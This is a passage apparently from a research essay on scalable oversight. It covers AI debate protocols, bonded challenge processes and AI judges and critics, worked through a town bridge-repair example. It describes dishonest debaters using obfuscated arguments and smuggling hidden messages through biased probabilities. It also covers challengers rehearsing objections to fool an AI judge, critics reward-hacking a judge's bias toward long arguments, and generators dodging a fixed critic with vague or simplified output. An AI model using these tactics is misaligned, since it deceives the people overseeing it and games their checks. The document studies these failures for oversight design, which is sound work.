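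The judge can draw a conclusion about the whole argument from the last statement reached because of how the debaters choose subclaims. If every false claim has at least one false subclaim, a skilled opponent can keep choosing a false subclaim until the judge sees an obvious falsehood. If the claim is true and its supporter uses only true subclaims, every attack ends at a true statement. In Irving and colleagues' mathematical model, a judge who watches two perfect debaters can settle much harder questions than one who checks a written proof alone.

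A referee can run one instruction of a program without considering what it means, but debate needs several further assumptions. The judge has to rule correctly on the last statement without having seen most of the argument. The subclaims must together imply the claim, or a false conclusion could rest on true subclaims. The two debaters must not collude, and the honest one must be able to find the false subclaim.

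### Flaws that nobody can locate

The assumption that the honest debater can find the flaw fails for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments in which neither side can locate the flaw with reasonable effort. For example, the dishonest debater might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The honest debater can quickly test the number and learn that the claim is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method could find them in any practical amount of time.

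The dishonest debater now argues that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these subclaims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. The smaller factor can have up to 300 digits, so the honest debater would have to guess the correct half about 1,000 times in a row before the judge could check a single candidate by division. After one wrong guess, all the dishonest debater's remaining claims are true, so the honest debater loses.

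The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the factor is either, since it only has to list plausible subclaims. The accountants never faced this problem because each had a complete record, and they could compare the two to see where to look. In the factor example, the honest debater could explain the quick test to the judge instead. But an engineer who feels sure that a schedule is too tight because she has seen 30 like it fail may have no such test.

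#### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits how much work the honest debater has to do. In the original theory, the honest debater might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. In this version, the debate is about the outcome of a fixed procedure, which could be written in ordinary language and may call for human judgment at some steps. The honest debater can win with work that grows only polynomially with the size of the task, even if its opponent has far more computing power. The debate is called "doubly efficient" because the judge also does little work.

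People's answers to the same question vary, so the debate can't rely on plain cross-examination. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the version of the protocol that allows for this variation. At each step, the first debater states the probability of a "yes", such as a 70 percent chance that an engineer would call a crack serious. The debaters then generate a random number that neither can control, use it to turn the probability into a definite yes or no, and go on to the next step. The second debater can stop at any point to object to a probability. The judge then puts that one question to people many times and compares their answers with the stated probability.

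If the claim is true, the first debater has a strategy that wins at least two-thirds of the time, whatever the second does. The proof requires the procedure to be "K-Lipschitz", which limits how sensitive it is to small errors. If the probability of a "yes" shifts by at most one percentage point at each step, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by at most K points.

Some procedures have a high K. Suppose a plan passes only if engineers separately approve all 40 of its bridges. If the probability of approval drops from 100 to 99 percent for each bridge, the probability that the plan passes drops from 100 to 67 percent. A one-point drop for each bridge causes a 33-point drop for the plan, so K is at least 33.

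The number of answers the judge needs doesn't depend on the length of the debate, but it grows with the square of K. Holland and colleagues' protocol, as written, requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question when K = 1 and more than 20 billion when K = 33. A practical version might need far fewer, but the proof doesn't show that a panel of ten engineers would be enough.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the human judgments behind the verdict are correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of this kind define correctness by human judgments. If most engineers underestimate a certain type of crack, an honest debate will reproduce their mistake. The theorem doesn't help with the 600-digit number either, because the honest debater would have to be able to carry out the whole procedure, and nobody can test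 every possible factor.

#### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

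Suppose the prover divides the possible factors of the 600-digit number into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The estimator doesn't know which range contains one, so it gives each subclaim a probability of 99.9 percent. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all 1,000 are true is about 37 percent, which isn't enough to establish that the number is prime. To do better, the prover would have to point to a range where the estimate is wrong, which it doesn't know enough to do.

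The same caution can defeat an honest prover. If a true conclusion depends on 1,000 true steps, and the estimator gives each step a 99.9 percent probability, the conclusion also gets 37 percent. The estimate for each step is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so the prover has no large error to point to.

The theorem therefore applies only when the prover has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. Five independent inspections that all found the same crack make a stable argument, because doubting any one of them barely weakens the conclusion. With a stable argument, an honest debater can win using about as much computing power as its opponent. This is an improvement over having to guess the right half 1,000 times, but the theorem doesn't establish how many practical questions have stable arguments.

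#### What the judge learns besides the verdict

Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can win honestly and still influence the judge on another matter. In their example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe could choose evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance, which nobody asked it to prove.

Their mathematical model covers a narrow version of this. In doubly-efficient debate, the first debater moves each stated probability slightly up or down, depending on a hidden yes-or-no message. With K = 1, shifts of less than about 0.04 percentage points leave its chance of winning within about 1.3 points of what it should be. But the shifts all point the same way, so the record of the debate gradually reveals the message. The information revealed grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift.

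At 0.04 points per step, revealing most of the message would take on the order of millions of steps, so this leak hardly matters in a short debate. The proof also assumes that no step is nearly certain. A debater could probably influence a human judge much more by choosing which true facts to mention, or in what order, but the model doesn't measure this.

Holland and colleagues suggest letting the second debater also object to the average error over many recent steps. Random errors tend to cancel out but a deliberate bias doesn't, so a longer window reveals a smaller bias. The window has to cover at least 256 steps to catch shifts small enough to leave the verdict intact. In their theorem, an unbiased debater then still wins at least 60 percent of debates in which its claim is true, and one with a detectable bias wins less than 1 percent. This protection adds to the judge's work, because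 the judge has to check every step in the window.

### One AI system and one reviewer

If nobody challenges a piece of work, the client may have to question the solver directly. Zhang and colleagues study this case with a language model that makes a claim and a person who checks parts of it. They ask how many checks the person must make before accepting the claim, given that she sometimes makes mistakes too.

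Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and let c be the lowest probability that the reviewer executes the check correctly. A false claim then passes one check with a probability of at most:

1 − c(1 − q)

She multiplies these limits together as the claim passes checks and accepts it once the product falls to her target, such as 5 percent. She rejects the claim if it fails any check. Zhang and colleagues prove that she will accept a false claim no more often than her target allows, even if the model adapts its answers to her questions. A true claim is accepted with a probability of at least the product of the model's and the reviewer's success rates over all the rounds, so each extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail.

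One of their examples is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as no speaker appearing in two rooms at once. The organizer draws requirements at random and checks them correctly 90 percent of the time. A schedule that breaks one requirement has up to a 99.1 percent chance of passing each check, so she needs 332 passed checks to ensure that such a schedule would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all.

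Going through the whole list twice would miss the problem at most 1 percent of the time. It would take only 200 checks, fewer than random draws would need, because random draws repeat some requirements and skip others. But with that many checks, a reviewer who makes a mistake in one out of ten could reject almost any correct schedule, so she would need to recheck each apparent failure before rejecting a schedule.

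Splitting the work can help even when a full check is possible. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two matrices in full with running five short random tests of the answer, each of which catches a wrong answer at least half the time. They assume that a person makes a mistake in about 6 percent of full multiplications, which is above their 5 percent target. The five tests let through at most 3.3 percent of wrong answers and accept at least 91 percent of correct ones. This comparison depends entirely on how often people make mistakes in each procedure, and they chose those rates for illustration. They simulated the dialogue only with AI models, and a model's acceptance of an answer was a useful sign of accuracy in some pairings but not in others.

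The guarantees require a claim that is definitely true or false. Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work and contested judgments, and they assume someone can justify a value for q. The conference organizer can justify one because she writes the full list of requirements before the dialogue starts, so the model can't influence the list.

### The load rating and the order of repairs

The resident who found the wrong load rating in the bridge plan can narrow her dispute in one step by pointing out that the plan lists 28 tonnes and the inspection report lists 18. The judge doesn't need to know anything about the other 39 bridges.

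The agent might reply that it calculated the 28 tonnes itself and that the report is out of date. The resident can then ask for the calculation. If it has 50 steps, and she has hired an engineer to do the calculation separately, six rounds of bisection will find a step where the two versions differ. One might have used 12 millimetres for the thickness of a steel plate and the other 9, and an inspector can settle that by measuring the plate with a gauge.

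This settles whether the figure is wrong, but the judge may also want to know whether the error affected the schedule. If a program produced the schedule from the load ratings, the judge can run it again with the correct figure. If the agent weighed the ratings against many other considerations without recording how, the judge has no step to repeat.

The retired engineer's objection to the order of repairs is much harder to narrow. She says that starting with the ring-road bridge would save 90 days of diversions. The agent replies that this would leave one of the river crossings unrepaired for another year. If corrosion ruined it in that time, the town would have to replace it, closing the crossing for 900 days.

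The two sides can agree on all of this and still disagree about the risk. The engineer puts the chance of ruinous corrosion at 8 percent, so the delay loses an average of 72 days and her order is better by 18 days. The agent puts it at 12 percent, so the delay loses an average of 108 days and its own order is better by 18 days. The two orders break even at 10 percent. The disagreement is now about a single number, but the judge can't look it up, and competent engineers could defend either estimate.

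Other estimates matter besides the one for corrosion. The engineer's 90 days depend on a traffic forecast, and her plan might cost $200,000 more. The judge could agree with her about the traffic and with the agent about the corrosion. To decide who wins, the judge would then have to combine all the estimates and decide how much a day without diversions is worth to the town. The brief doesn't include that value, so the judge has to do the work that narrowing was supposed to avoid.

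In the terms of prover-estimator debate, neither side has a stable argument, because changing one estimate by two or three points reverses the conclusion. The town can tolerate this when the two options are nearly equal. If the true risk is 8 percent, ruling for the agent loses an average of 18 days, far fewer than the 90 in dispute. Instability is more worrying when it arises because the conclusion depends on a long chain of steps, since a great deal may then be at stake.

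### What resists splitting

The repair order is an example of overall balance, a property of the whole plan rather than any single entry. Another example is whether the plan spreads closures fairly across the town. Part of this question can be split into smaller ones, since the two sides can add up the days of closure in each district and bisection will find any mistake in the sum. But if the east side has half the bridges and gets 60 percent of the closures, someone still has to decide whether that is too much, and examining the bridges one by one won't help.

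People who see only part of an argument may also judge that part poorly. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and others in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges' opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Omissions are hard to notice because every step in the record can be correct. Someone who checked each entry for the 39 bridges in the plan would never come across the missing footbridge. Once somebody notices an omission, it is easy to show, since the challenger only has to name what is missing. The town can make omissions easier to notice by requiring the agent to state that its list is complete and to say which register it used, which gives the resident a definite claim to challenge. This works less well for a missing idea, such as a cheaper repair method, because no register lists everything the agent could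 have considered.

Many small weaknesses can add up to a serious one. Suppose the agent's cost estimates for the 40 bridges are all 8 percent too low. If honest estimates are typically off by 10 percent, no single estimate would look suspicious, but a $20 million plan would be short by about $1.6 million.

A test like the one Holland and colleagues propose for biased debaters might catch this. If honest errors are independent, the average of 40 estimates should typically be off by only about 1.6 percent (10 percent divided by the square root of 40). An average 8 percent too low is off by five times that much. However, a challenger would need independent estimates for all 40 bridges, which could cost more than the bond is worth. She would also have to rule out a common cause, such as a rise in steel prices that made every honest estimate too low. Even if she succeeded, she wouldn't have identified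 a specific wrong entry to penalize.

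## How reliable the judge must be

Even when the two sides have narrowed a dispute to one point, the judge can rule incorrectly, either rejecting a valid challenge or upholding an invalid one. Shi and Joo's falsification condition leaves out this risk because it assumes that a challenger who is right will always win the solver's bond.

### What mistaken rulings do to incentives

The following calculation extends Shi and Joo's condition and doesn't come from their paper. Suppose the judge rules correctly with probability a, whichever side is right. The solver's bond is B, the challenger's bond is C, and a challenge costs F. A justified challenge is then worth, on average:

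aB − (1 − a)C − F

An unjustified challenge is worth:

(1 − a)B − aC − F

The expected gain from being right rather than wrong is (2a − 1)(B + C), where a is the probability that the judge rules correctly and B and C are the two bonds. With a perfect judge, the gain is the sum of both bonds. With a judge who tosses a coin, a is 0.5 and the gain is zero, however large the bonds are.

Suppose the agent's bond on the bridge plan is $10,000, a challenge costs $500 and requires a $1,000 bond, and the judge is right 70 percent of the time. A justified challenge earns $6,200 on average. But attacking a correct plan also earns $1,800 on average, because the challenger wins an average of $3,000 and loses $700 in forfeited bonds and $500 in costs. People could then profit by challenging every plan. The challenger's bond would have to be about $3,571 to make attacking correct plans unprofitable.

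Even that is too low if false challengers have lower costs. Most of the $500 pays for reading the plan, which someone who makes up an objection can skip. If her costs are close to zero, the challenger's bond has to be (1 − a) / a times the solver's bond, or about $4,286.

A larger challenger's bond also discourages honest residents, who sometimes lose it by mistake. To keep them interested, the solver's bond has to rise as well. If a resident pays F to read each plan and challenges only the bad ones, she breaks even when the solver's bond is:

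(F / P<sub>e</sub>) × a / (2a − 1)

This is Shi and Joo's minimum multiplied by a factor that depends on the judge. If reading a plan costs $500 and 5 percent of plans contain an error, the smallest bonds that both attract honest challengers and deter false ones are:

| Judge's accuracy | Solver's bond | Challenger's bond |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10,000 | $0 |
| 90% | $11,250 | $1,250 |
| 80% | $13,333 | $3,333 |
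| 70% | $17,500 | $7,500 |
| 60% | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| 55% | $55,000 | $45,000 |

A judge who is right 90 percent of the time is almost as good as a perfect one, but the bonds rise steeply when accuracy falls below about 70 percent. Few residents could post a $20,000 bond over a footbridge, even if they were sure they were right.

The judge needs to be accurate on disputed cases, which are usually harder than average. A judge who would rule correctly on 95 percent of all plans might be right on only 60 percent of the few that are disputed. False challengers can also choose objections that the judge is likely to get wrong. If she checks load ratings carefully but is easily confused about corrosion, they will file objections about corrosion.

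The size of the bonds also depends on which way the judge errs. Suppose a strict judge rejects 95 percent of unjustified challenges but upholds only half of the justified ones, for an average accuracy of 72.5 percent. The solver then needs a bond of about $21,100, but the challenger needs only $1,100. If the judge were right 72.5 percent of the time on both kinds of challenge, the solver would need about $16,100 and the challenger about $6,100. Putting the burden of proof on the challenger therefore makes sense when residents can't afford large bonds, although many bad plans will survive a justified challenge.

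### Token holders, jurors and experts

On UMA, any token holder can vote on any dispute, even if they have bet on the result. Kleros, a blockchain court, instead draws a small panel of jurors at random from people who have staked its token. People with more tokens are more likely to be selected, but someone who wants to bribe the panel can't know in advance who will be on it.

Larger panels help if jurors are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If each juror is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time and a majority of 15 is right 95 percent of the time. But if a case misleads most people, so that each juror has a 45 percent chance of being right, a majority of 15 is right 35 percent of the time.

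Kleros, like UMA, rewards jurors who vote with the majority. Suppose a bridge plan has a subtle flaw that only one person in five can see, and a juror on a panel of three sees it. If the other two vote honestly, she has a 36 percent chance of being in the majority if she votes that the plan is flawed and a 96 percent chance if she votes that it is fine, so she is more likely to be rewarded for the wrong vote.

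A court could weaken this incentive by mixing in old cases whose answers it has established by other means and paying jurors for getting those right. This would work for load ratings, but nobody has a stock of repair orders with known answers.

An engineer is more likely to see the subtle flaw and, unlike an anonymous juror, has a professional reputation to lose. But the two sides have to trust one person, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a surprising ruling reflects her knowledge or her prejudices. Experience doesn't remove the usual errors of judgment either. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) notes that even trained judges are prone to anchoring, giving too much weight to the first thing they hear.

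### What ends a chain of appeals

Appeals can correct many mistakes if the fee discourages people who deserved to lose. Suppose the two bonds add up to $11,000, the winner takes both, and an appeal panel is right 90 percent of the time. Before the fee, someone who lost unjustly can expect to gain $9,900 by appealing, while someone who deserved to lose can expect $1,100. A non-refundable fee between these amounts makes appealing worthwhile only for the person who lost unjustly.

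If a judge is right 70 percent of the time, an appeal panel is right 90 percent of the time, and only people who lost unjustly appeal, the final ruling is right 97 percent of the time. This is better than the panel would do alone, because the judge's correct rulings are never appealed. But the calculation assumes that both sides know who is right and that the panel's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. If the same argument confuses both the judge and the panel, and the panel corrects only half of the judge's mistakes, the final ruling is right 85 percent of the time.

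A chain of appeals must end with a ruling that nobody reviews. In Shi and Joo's protocol, it ends when nobody stakes money against the latest ruling, which may happen because everyone accepts it or because those who object have run out of money. If the required stake starts at $1,000 and doubles with each appeal, the tenth appeal requires $512,000, so a rich party can win a bad case by outlasting a poorer one. Strangers could fund the poorer side's appeal for a share of the winnings, but only if they expected the next judge to rule for that side.

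Kleros instead enlarges the panel on appeal. By default, each appeal doubles the number of jurors and adds one, so a case that starts with 3 jurors has 511 after seven appeals. If people keep appealing, the panel eventually includes most of the active jurors, and the final decision is close to a UMA vote.

A reliable final court can improve earlier rulings without hearing many cases. If everyone expects it to notice a wrong load rating, a judge who ignores one can expect to lose money on appeal. But when the dispute is about the order of repairs, earlier judges can only guess what the final court would prefer, and the threat of appeal encourages them to rule on that guess instead of forming their own view.

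### AI models as judges

AI models could rule on many more disputes than people can. UMA's experimental bot answers a question for about half a cent, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a thesis by Tarun Kota at Yale.

Kota gave three models the same web sources and tested them on 1,189 yes-or-no questions that staff at Kalshi had already settled. Individually, the models were right on 81 to 82 percent of the questions. A vote of their independent answers, weighted by confidence, was right on 83.43 percent, which is only 12 more correct answers than the best single model gave.

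If the three models' errors had been independent, a simple majority would have been right about 91 percent of the time. But the models tended to get the same questions wrong, with correlations of 0.529 to 0.689 between their errors (0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones). One question was whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. All three models saw estimates that added up to about $825 billion. They all wrongly answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law, so a majority vote could not correct the error.

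Some of this correlation probably comes from the shared sources. For example, the search failed to find that the actor Glen Powell had hosted *Saturday Night Live*, so none of the models could find out. Models that searched separately might make more varied mistakes. But *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, also found little benefit from voting. Its best panel of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, just 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the best judges shared most of their mistakes.

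In a separate test, Kota had the models read one another's reasoning and then answer again. Accuracy was only about 76 percent. Kota attributes this to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but only 88 individual answers changed after the discussion, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, far too few to explain a drop of seven points. The models were already doing worse before they saw one another's reasoning. When all three initially agreed, they were right 80 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent in the test without discussion. A difference in the instructions may have been the cause.

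When all three models gave the same answer in the test without discussion, and their average confidence was high, they were right 97.87 percent of the time. These answers covered 47 percent of the questions, so a platform could accept them and send the rest to people. But when the models disagreed, the majority was right only 57.82 percent of the time. People are more likely to dispute the kind of question on which models disagree, and if the judge were right only that often, the bonds in the bridge example would have to be about $37,000 and $27,000.

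The three models are small or dated by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably do better on the same questions. But every question had two possible answers and an official result, so a model's score on them is weak evidence of how well it would judge the order of repairs in a bridge plan.

#### AI models on UMA's disputes

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models with web access on 259 Polymarket questions that people had disputed and UMA had since resolved. Each model answered each question three times, and its most frequent answer was used. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final result on 89.58 percent of the questions, and the worst, a version of GPT-4o with web search, on 71.43 percent.

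A model can match UMA's result and still be wrong. If UMA was right on 90 percent of these questions, a model that agreed with it 89.58 percent of the time could be right on anywhere from about 80 to nearly 100 percent. In one market, traders disputed whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit when he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and trousers. The final result was no, so a model that answers no has predicted it correctly, but this doesn't show that the outfit wasn't a suit.

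The test may also have been easier than it looks. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a model that ignored the instruction could have found the decision online. In the record they give as typical, one dispute was followed by a second proposal that nobody contested. Under Polymarket's two-round procedure, such a question is settled without a vote by token holders.

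The models were much worse at predicting which questions people would dispute. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 questions, half of which had led to disputes, and the best was right 57 percent of the time. This is discouraging for clients who want a model to find unclear words in a brief before work begins. But people also dispute questions with clear rules when the evidence is confusing, and a model can't foresee that from the rules alone.

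UMA's bot suggests answers, but people make the final ruling. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) reports that the bot was about 78 percent accurate overall and about 95 percent accurate on questions that were neither premature nor ambiguous. It also describes a safeguard that rejects the bot's suggestion if the market price implies at least 85 percent confidence in the opposite answer. This catches faulty data, but it would also reject a correct answer that most traders had not expected.

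#### Rehearsing in front of the judge

False challengers have an extra advantage against an AI judge because they may be able to run the same model, test objections in private, and file only one that works. The judge's consistency, though usually desirable, makes this possible. In Wen and colleagues' test, the model Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 96 percent of questions.

Suppose each false objection has a 3 percent chance of fooling the judge. If the challenger tests 50 of them before filing, she has a 78 percent chance of finding at least one that does. She risks her bond only on that one, so she is almost certain to win even though the judge rejects 97 percent of false objections. A platform could make this harder by choosing the judge model at random after she files, but models that share most of their mistakes would still accept many of the same false objections.

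### When arguments help the judge

A judge in a challenge process hears an objection and usually the solver's reply. How much this helps depends on whether she lacks information or ability. If she doesn't know that the inspection report gives a load rating of 18 tonnes, she has an information gap, and the resident can close it by quoting the report. If she has read every document but can't tell how fast a steel plate will corrode, she has an ability gap, and another document may not help.

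The early successes of debate mostly involved information gaps. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and others, AI debaters argued about a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see, so they could help simply by revealing the relevant passages. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage weakened when judges could read the text themselves. A 2024 study by Kenton and others, which included mathematics, coding and logic problems, found smaller gains.

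These studies compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser, who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes a 2024 finding that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made their verdicts less accurate. Zhang and colleagues note that when people acted as advisers in such experiments, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the evidence. A client is in a similar position to these judges if nobody challenges the solver's work.

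#### Judges who can see everything

Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges that had no information gap. Each judge saw a programming problem or a logic puzzle along with a proposed solution. Some judges also heard from a critic, a stronger model that said whether it agreed with the solution and why. In three of five pairs of models, these judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer bad solutions than judges that heard only from the solver. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

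In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts when it heard only from the solver, but in only 16 to 31 percent when there was also a critic. These two conditions plausibly explain the successes, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

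Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further exchanges hardly changed the verdicts. This suggests a challenge process could work without long hearings. However, these critics were free to agree with the solver and had no bond to win. A challenger who is paid for finding fault may invent an objection, which makes the solver's reply more important.

#### People and AI models as judges of debates

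*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Each participant either read a short debate between two copies of a stronger AI model or heard from a single AI adviser.

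Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who judged a debate on their own. It fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those who heard from one adviser, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve, and its final accuracy was not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Accuracy after the debate was higher, at 65.3 percent, when Carro and colleagues combined the answers of participants in groups and gave more weight to confident answers. In the bridge example, raising the judge's accuracy from 57.6 to 65.3 percent would reduce the solver's bond from about $38,000 to $21,000. Letting people discuss the case after the debate didn't improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent afterwards.

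AI judges benefited less from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. These models already knew many of the answers, so debate added little information. Panels of seven models were no more accurate than panels of three.

Discussion also made AI judges conform. In panels of three copies of the same model that had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answers 54 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for judges in the majority. Judges in the minority gave in even when they were right. But in seven-judge panels that mixed models from a pool of five, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different personas, so they can't tell whether the mix of models or the personas helped.

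#### Style and length

Liu and colleagues tested whether debaters can influence people through style alone. They asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories with a known culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's argument to make it longer, add jargon or logical fallacies, or repeat an early impression. The rewriting moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

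None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models, so the techniques may work less well in ordinary arguments. If a false challenger gained 8.6 percentage points in the original bridge example, she would win 38.6 percent of the time instead of 30, and the bond needed to deter her would rise from $3,571 to about $5,470.

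AI challengers can learn to exploit a judge's biases through training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge favoured long arguments, so in early runs the criticisms grew much longer and soon won almost every dispute, even though many of the solutions they defeated must have been correct.

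The researchers solved this by limiting each criticism to 150 words. With this limit, the judge remained reliable for much longer than when it saw only the solutions, and the model's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a limit prevents critics from making more nuanced points. The retired engineer, for example, would have to fit a traffic forecast, a rate of corrosion and the contractors' prices into 150 words, while the resident needs only one sentence to dispute the load rating.

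## What challengers find in practice

In the inspection game, anyone who inspects a bad bridge plan finds the error. In experiments with free-form work, however, people and AI models miss many errors and report some that don't exist. Missed errors lower the expected reward for checking, while false alarms take up the judge's time and put careful solvers' bonds at risk.

### Early experiments with AI critics

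*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an AI model could help people find faults in short summaries of stories and articles. Paid reviewers listed everything they thought was wrong with a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms written by the model. One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

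The researchers measured how many errors reviewers missed by having writers plant a hard-to-notice flaw in some summaries. Reviewers working alone found the flaw 27 percent of the time, and those with the model's help found it 45 percent of the time.

The people who wrote these misleading summaries also judged whether the reviewers' other objections were valid. The share they judged valid hardly changed, at 73 percent without help and 71 percent with it. But reviewers with help raised more objections, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. Invalid objections therefore rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, and a judge would have had about 70 percent more of them to reject.

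Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognize a poor summary but not explain what was wrong with it. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A challenger who cannot explain what is wrong has no objection to file, even if she is right that the work is bad.

OpenAI, where this research took place, later trained a model called CriticGPT to criticize computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) explains how the model learned from bugs that contractors had inserted into code and described. On code with naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred the model's criticisms to those of human contractors in 63 percent of cases. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

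A critic can also be right for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long answers in fields such as medicine, mathematics and programming, in which experts have identified the errors. Researchers can use these answers to test whether a critic identifies the actual flaw or only says that the answer is flawed. Some programming examples contain an argument that gives the right verdict on a program but misdescribes what is wrong with it. Similarly, a resident might say that a bridge's load rating is wrong because the bridge has rusted, when the agent copied the number incorrectly. If the judge upholds her challenge, the town may still not know what to correct.

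### A critic that chooses what to check

Suppose a short biography contains 30 statements, one of which is false. Checking every statement takes 30 searches, but someone who can pick out the false one needs only one search to reject the biography. If each criterion scores 1 when the work satisfies it and 0 when it doesn't, work that has to satisfy every criterion passes only if its lowest score is 1. The criterion worth checking is therefore the one the work is most likely to fail.

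*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains two AI models, a generator and a critic, against each other. The generator writes a text or a program, the critic names one thing that is probably wrong with it, and an outside validator checks only that. For biographies, the validator compares the disputed statement with Wikipedia. For programs, the critic proposes a test case. The critic gets a point if the work fails the check, and the generator gets the point if it passes. Both models learn from the results, so the critic keeps adapting to the generator's current mistakes.

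The generator, critic and validator correspond to the solver, challenger and judge of a challenge process, with points instead of bonds. The table shows the average results for eight-sentence biographies of people the generator was not trained on.

| Training method | True statements | False statements | Factual accuracy score | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | none |
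| Checking every statement | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The test covered only 50 people, so the difference between 0.867 and 0.889 is not strong evidence that RLAC is more accurate. The evidence that RLAC needs fewer checks is much stronger, since it used less than a fifth as many.

Programs are closer to open-ended work because nobody can list every input that might make them fail. RLAC ran about 192,000 tests during training, compared with 7.86 million for a method that used a fixed set of tests. Across nine measures of coding ability, the model averaged 55.1 percent before training, 55.9 percent after training with the fixed tests, and 56.6 percent after training with RLAC. These gains are small, but they suggest that well-chosen tests can replace a much larger number of routine ones.

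#### Most objections were wrong

Just over 39 percent of the trained critic's tests exposed a real error in a program. In the biographies, about 60 percent of the statements the critic challenged late in training were true. These mistakes did little harm because the validator could easily check each objection and the critic was not penalized for being wrong.

The same critic would lose money on UMA. With Polymarket's usual bond, someone who is right 40 percent of the time would lose an average of $300 per dispute. If challengers are to pursue weak suspicions, they therefore need a cheap way to investigate them before anyone has to post a bond.

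#### What happens when the critic stops learning

Wu and colleagues also trained a generator against a critic that didn't learn. In the programming experiment, the share of this critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent within a few rounds. The critic's tests became minor variations on earlier ones, and the generator learned to avoid these tests by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs.

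The biographies had a similar problem. With a smaller generator, training against the fixed critic produced 17.8 true and 3.8 false statements per biography, while training against the learning critic produced 21.6 true and 4.8 false. Accuracy was slightly higher with the fixed critic because the generator wrote fewer statements that anyone could challenge. A bridge agent could do the same by writing "repair when appropriate" instead of giving a year. Nobody could prove that entry false, but it would be of little use to the town.

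The method also depends on a reliable validator, because the critic can't learn to find real errors if the validator doesn't reward it for finding them. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's rulings with random ones, the accuracy score fell to 0.607, slightly below the generator's score of 0.619 without training.

### Counting an answer as correct until someone refutes it

RLAC's validator could look up the answer or run a program. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider what to do when there is no answer key and people can no longer check a whole solution. They count an answer as correct if no adversary convincingly refutes it, and call such an answer "critique-resilient".

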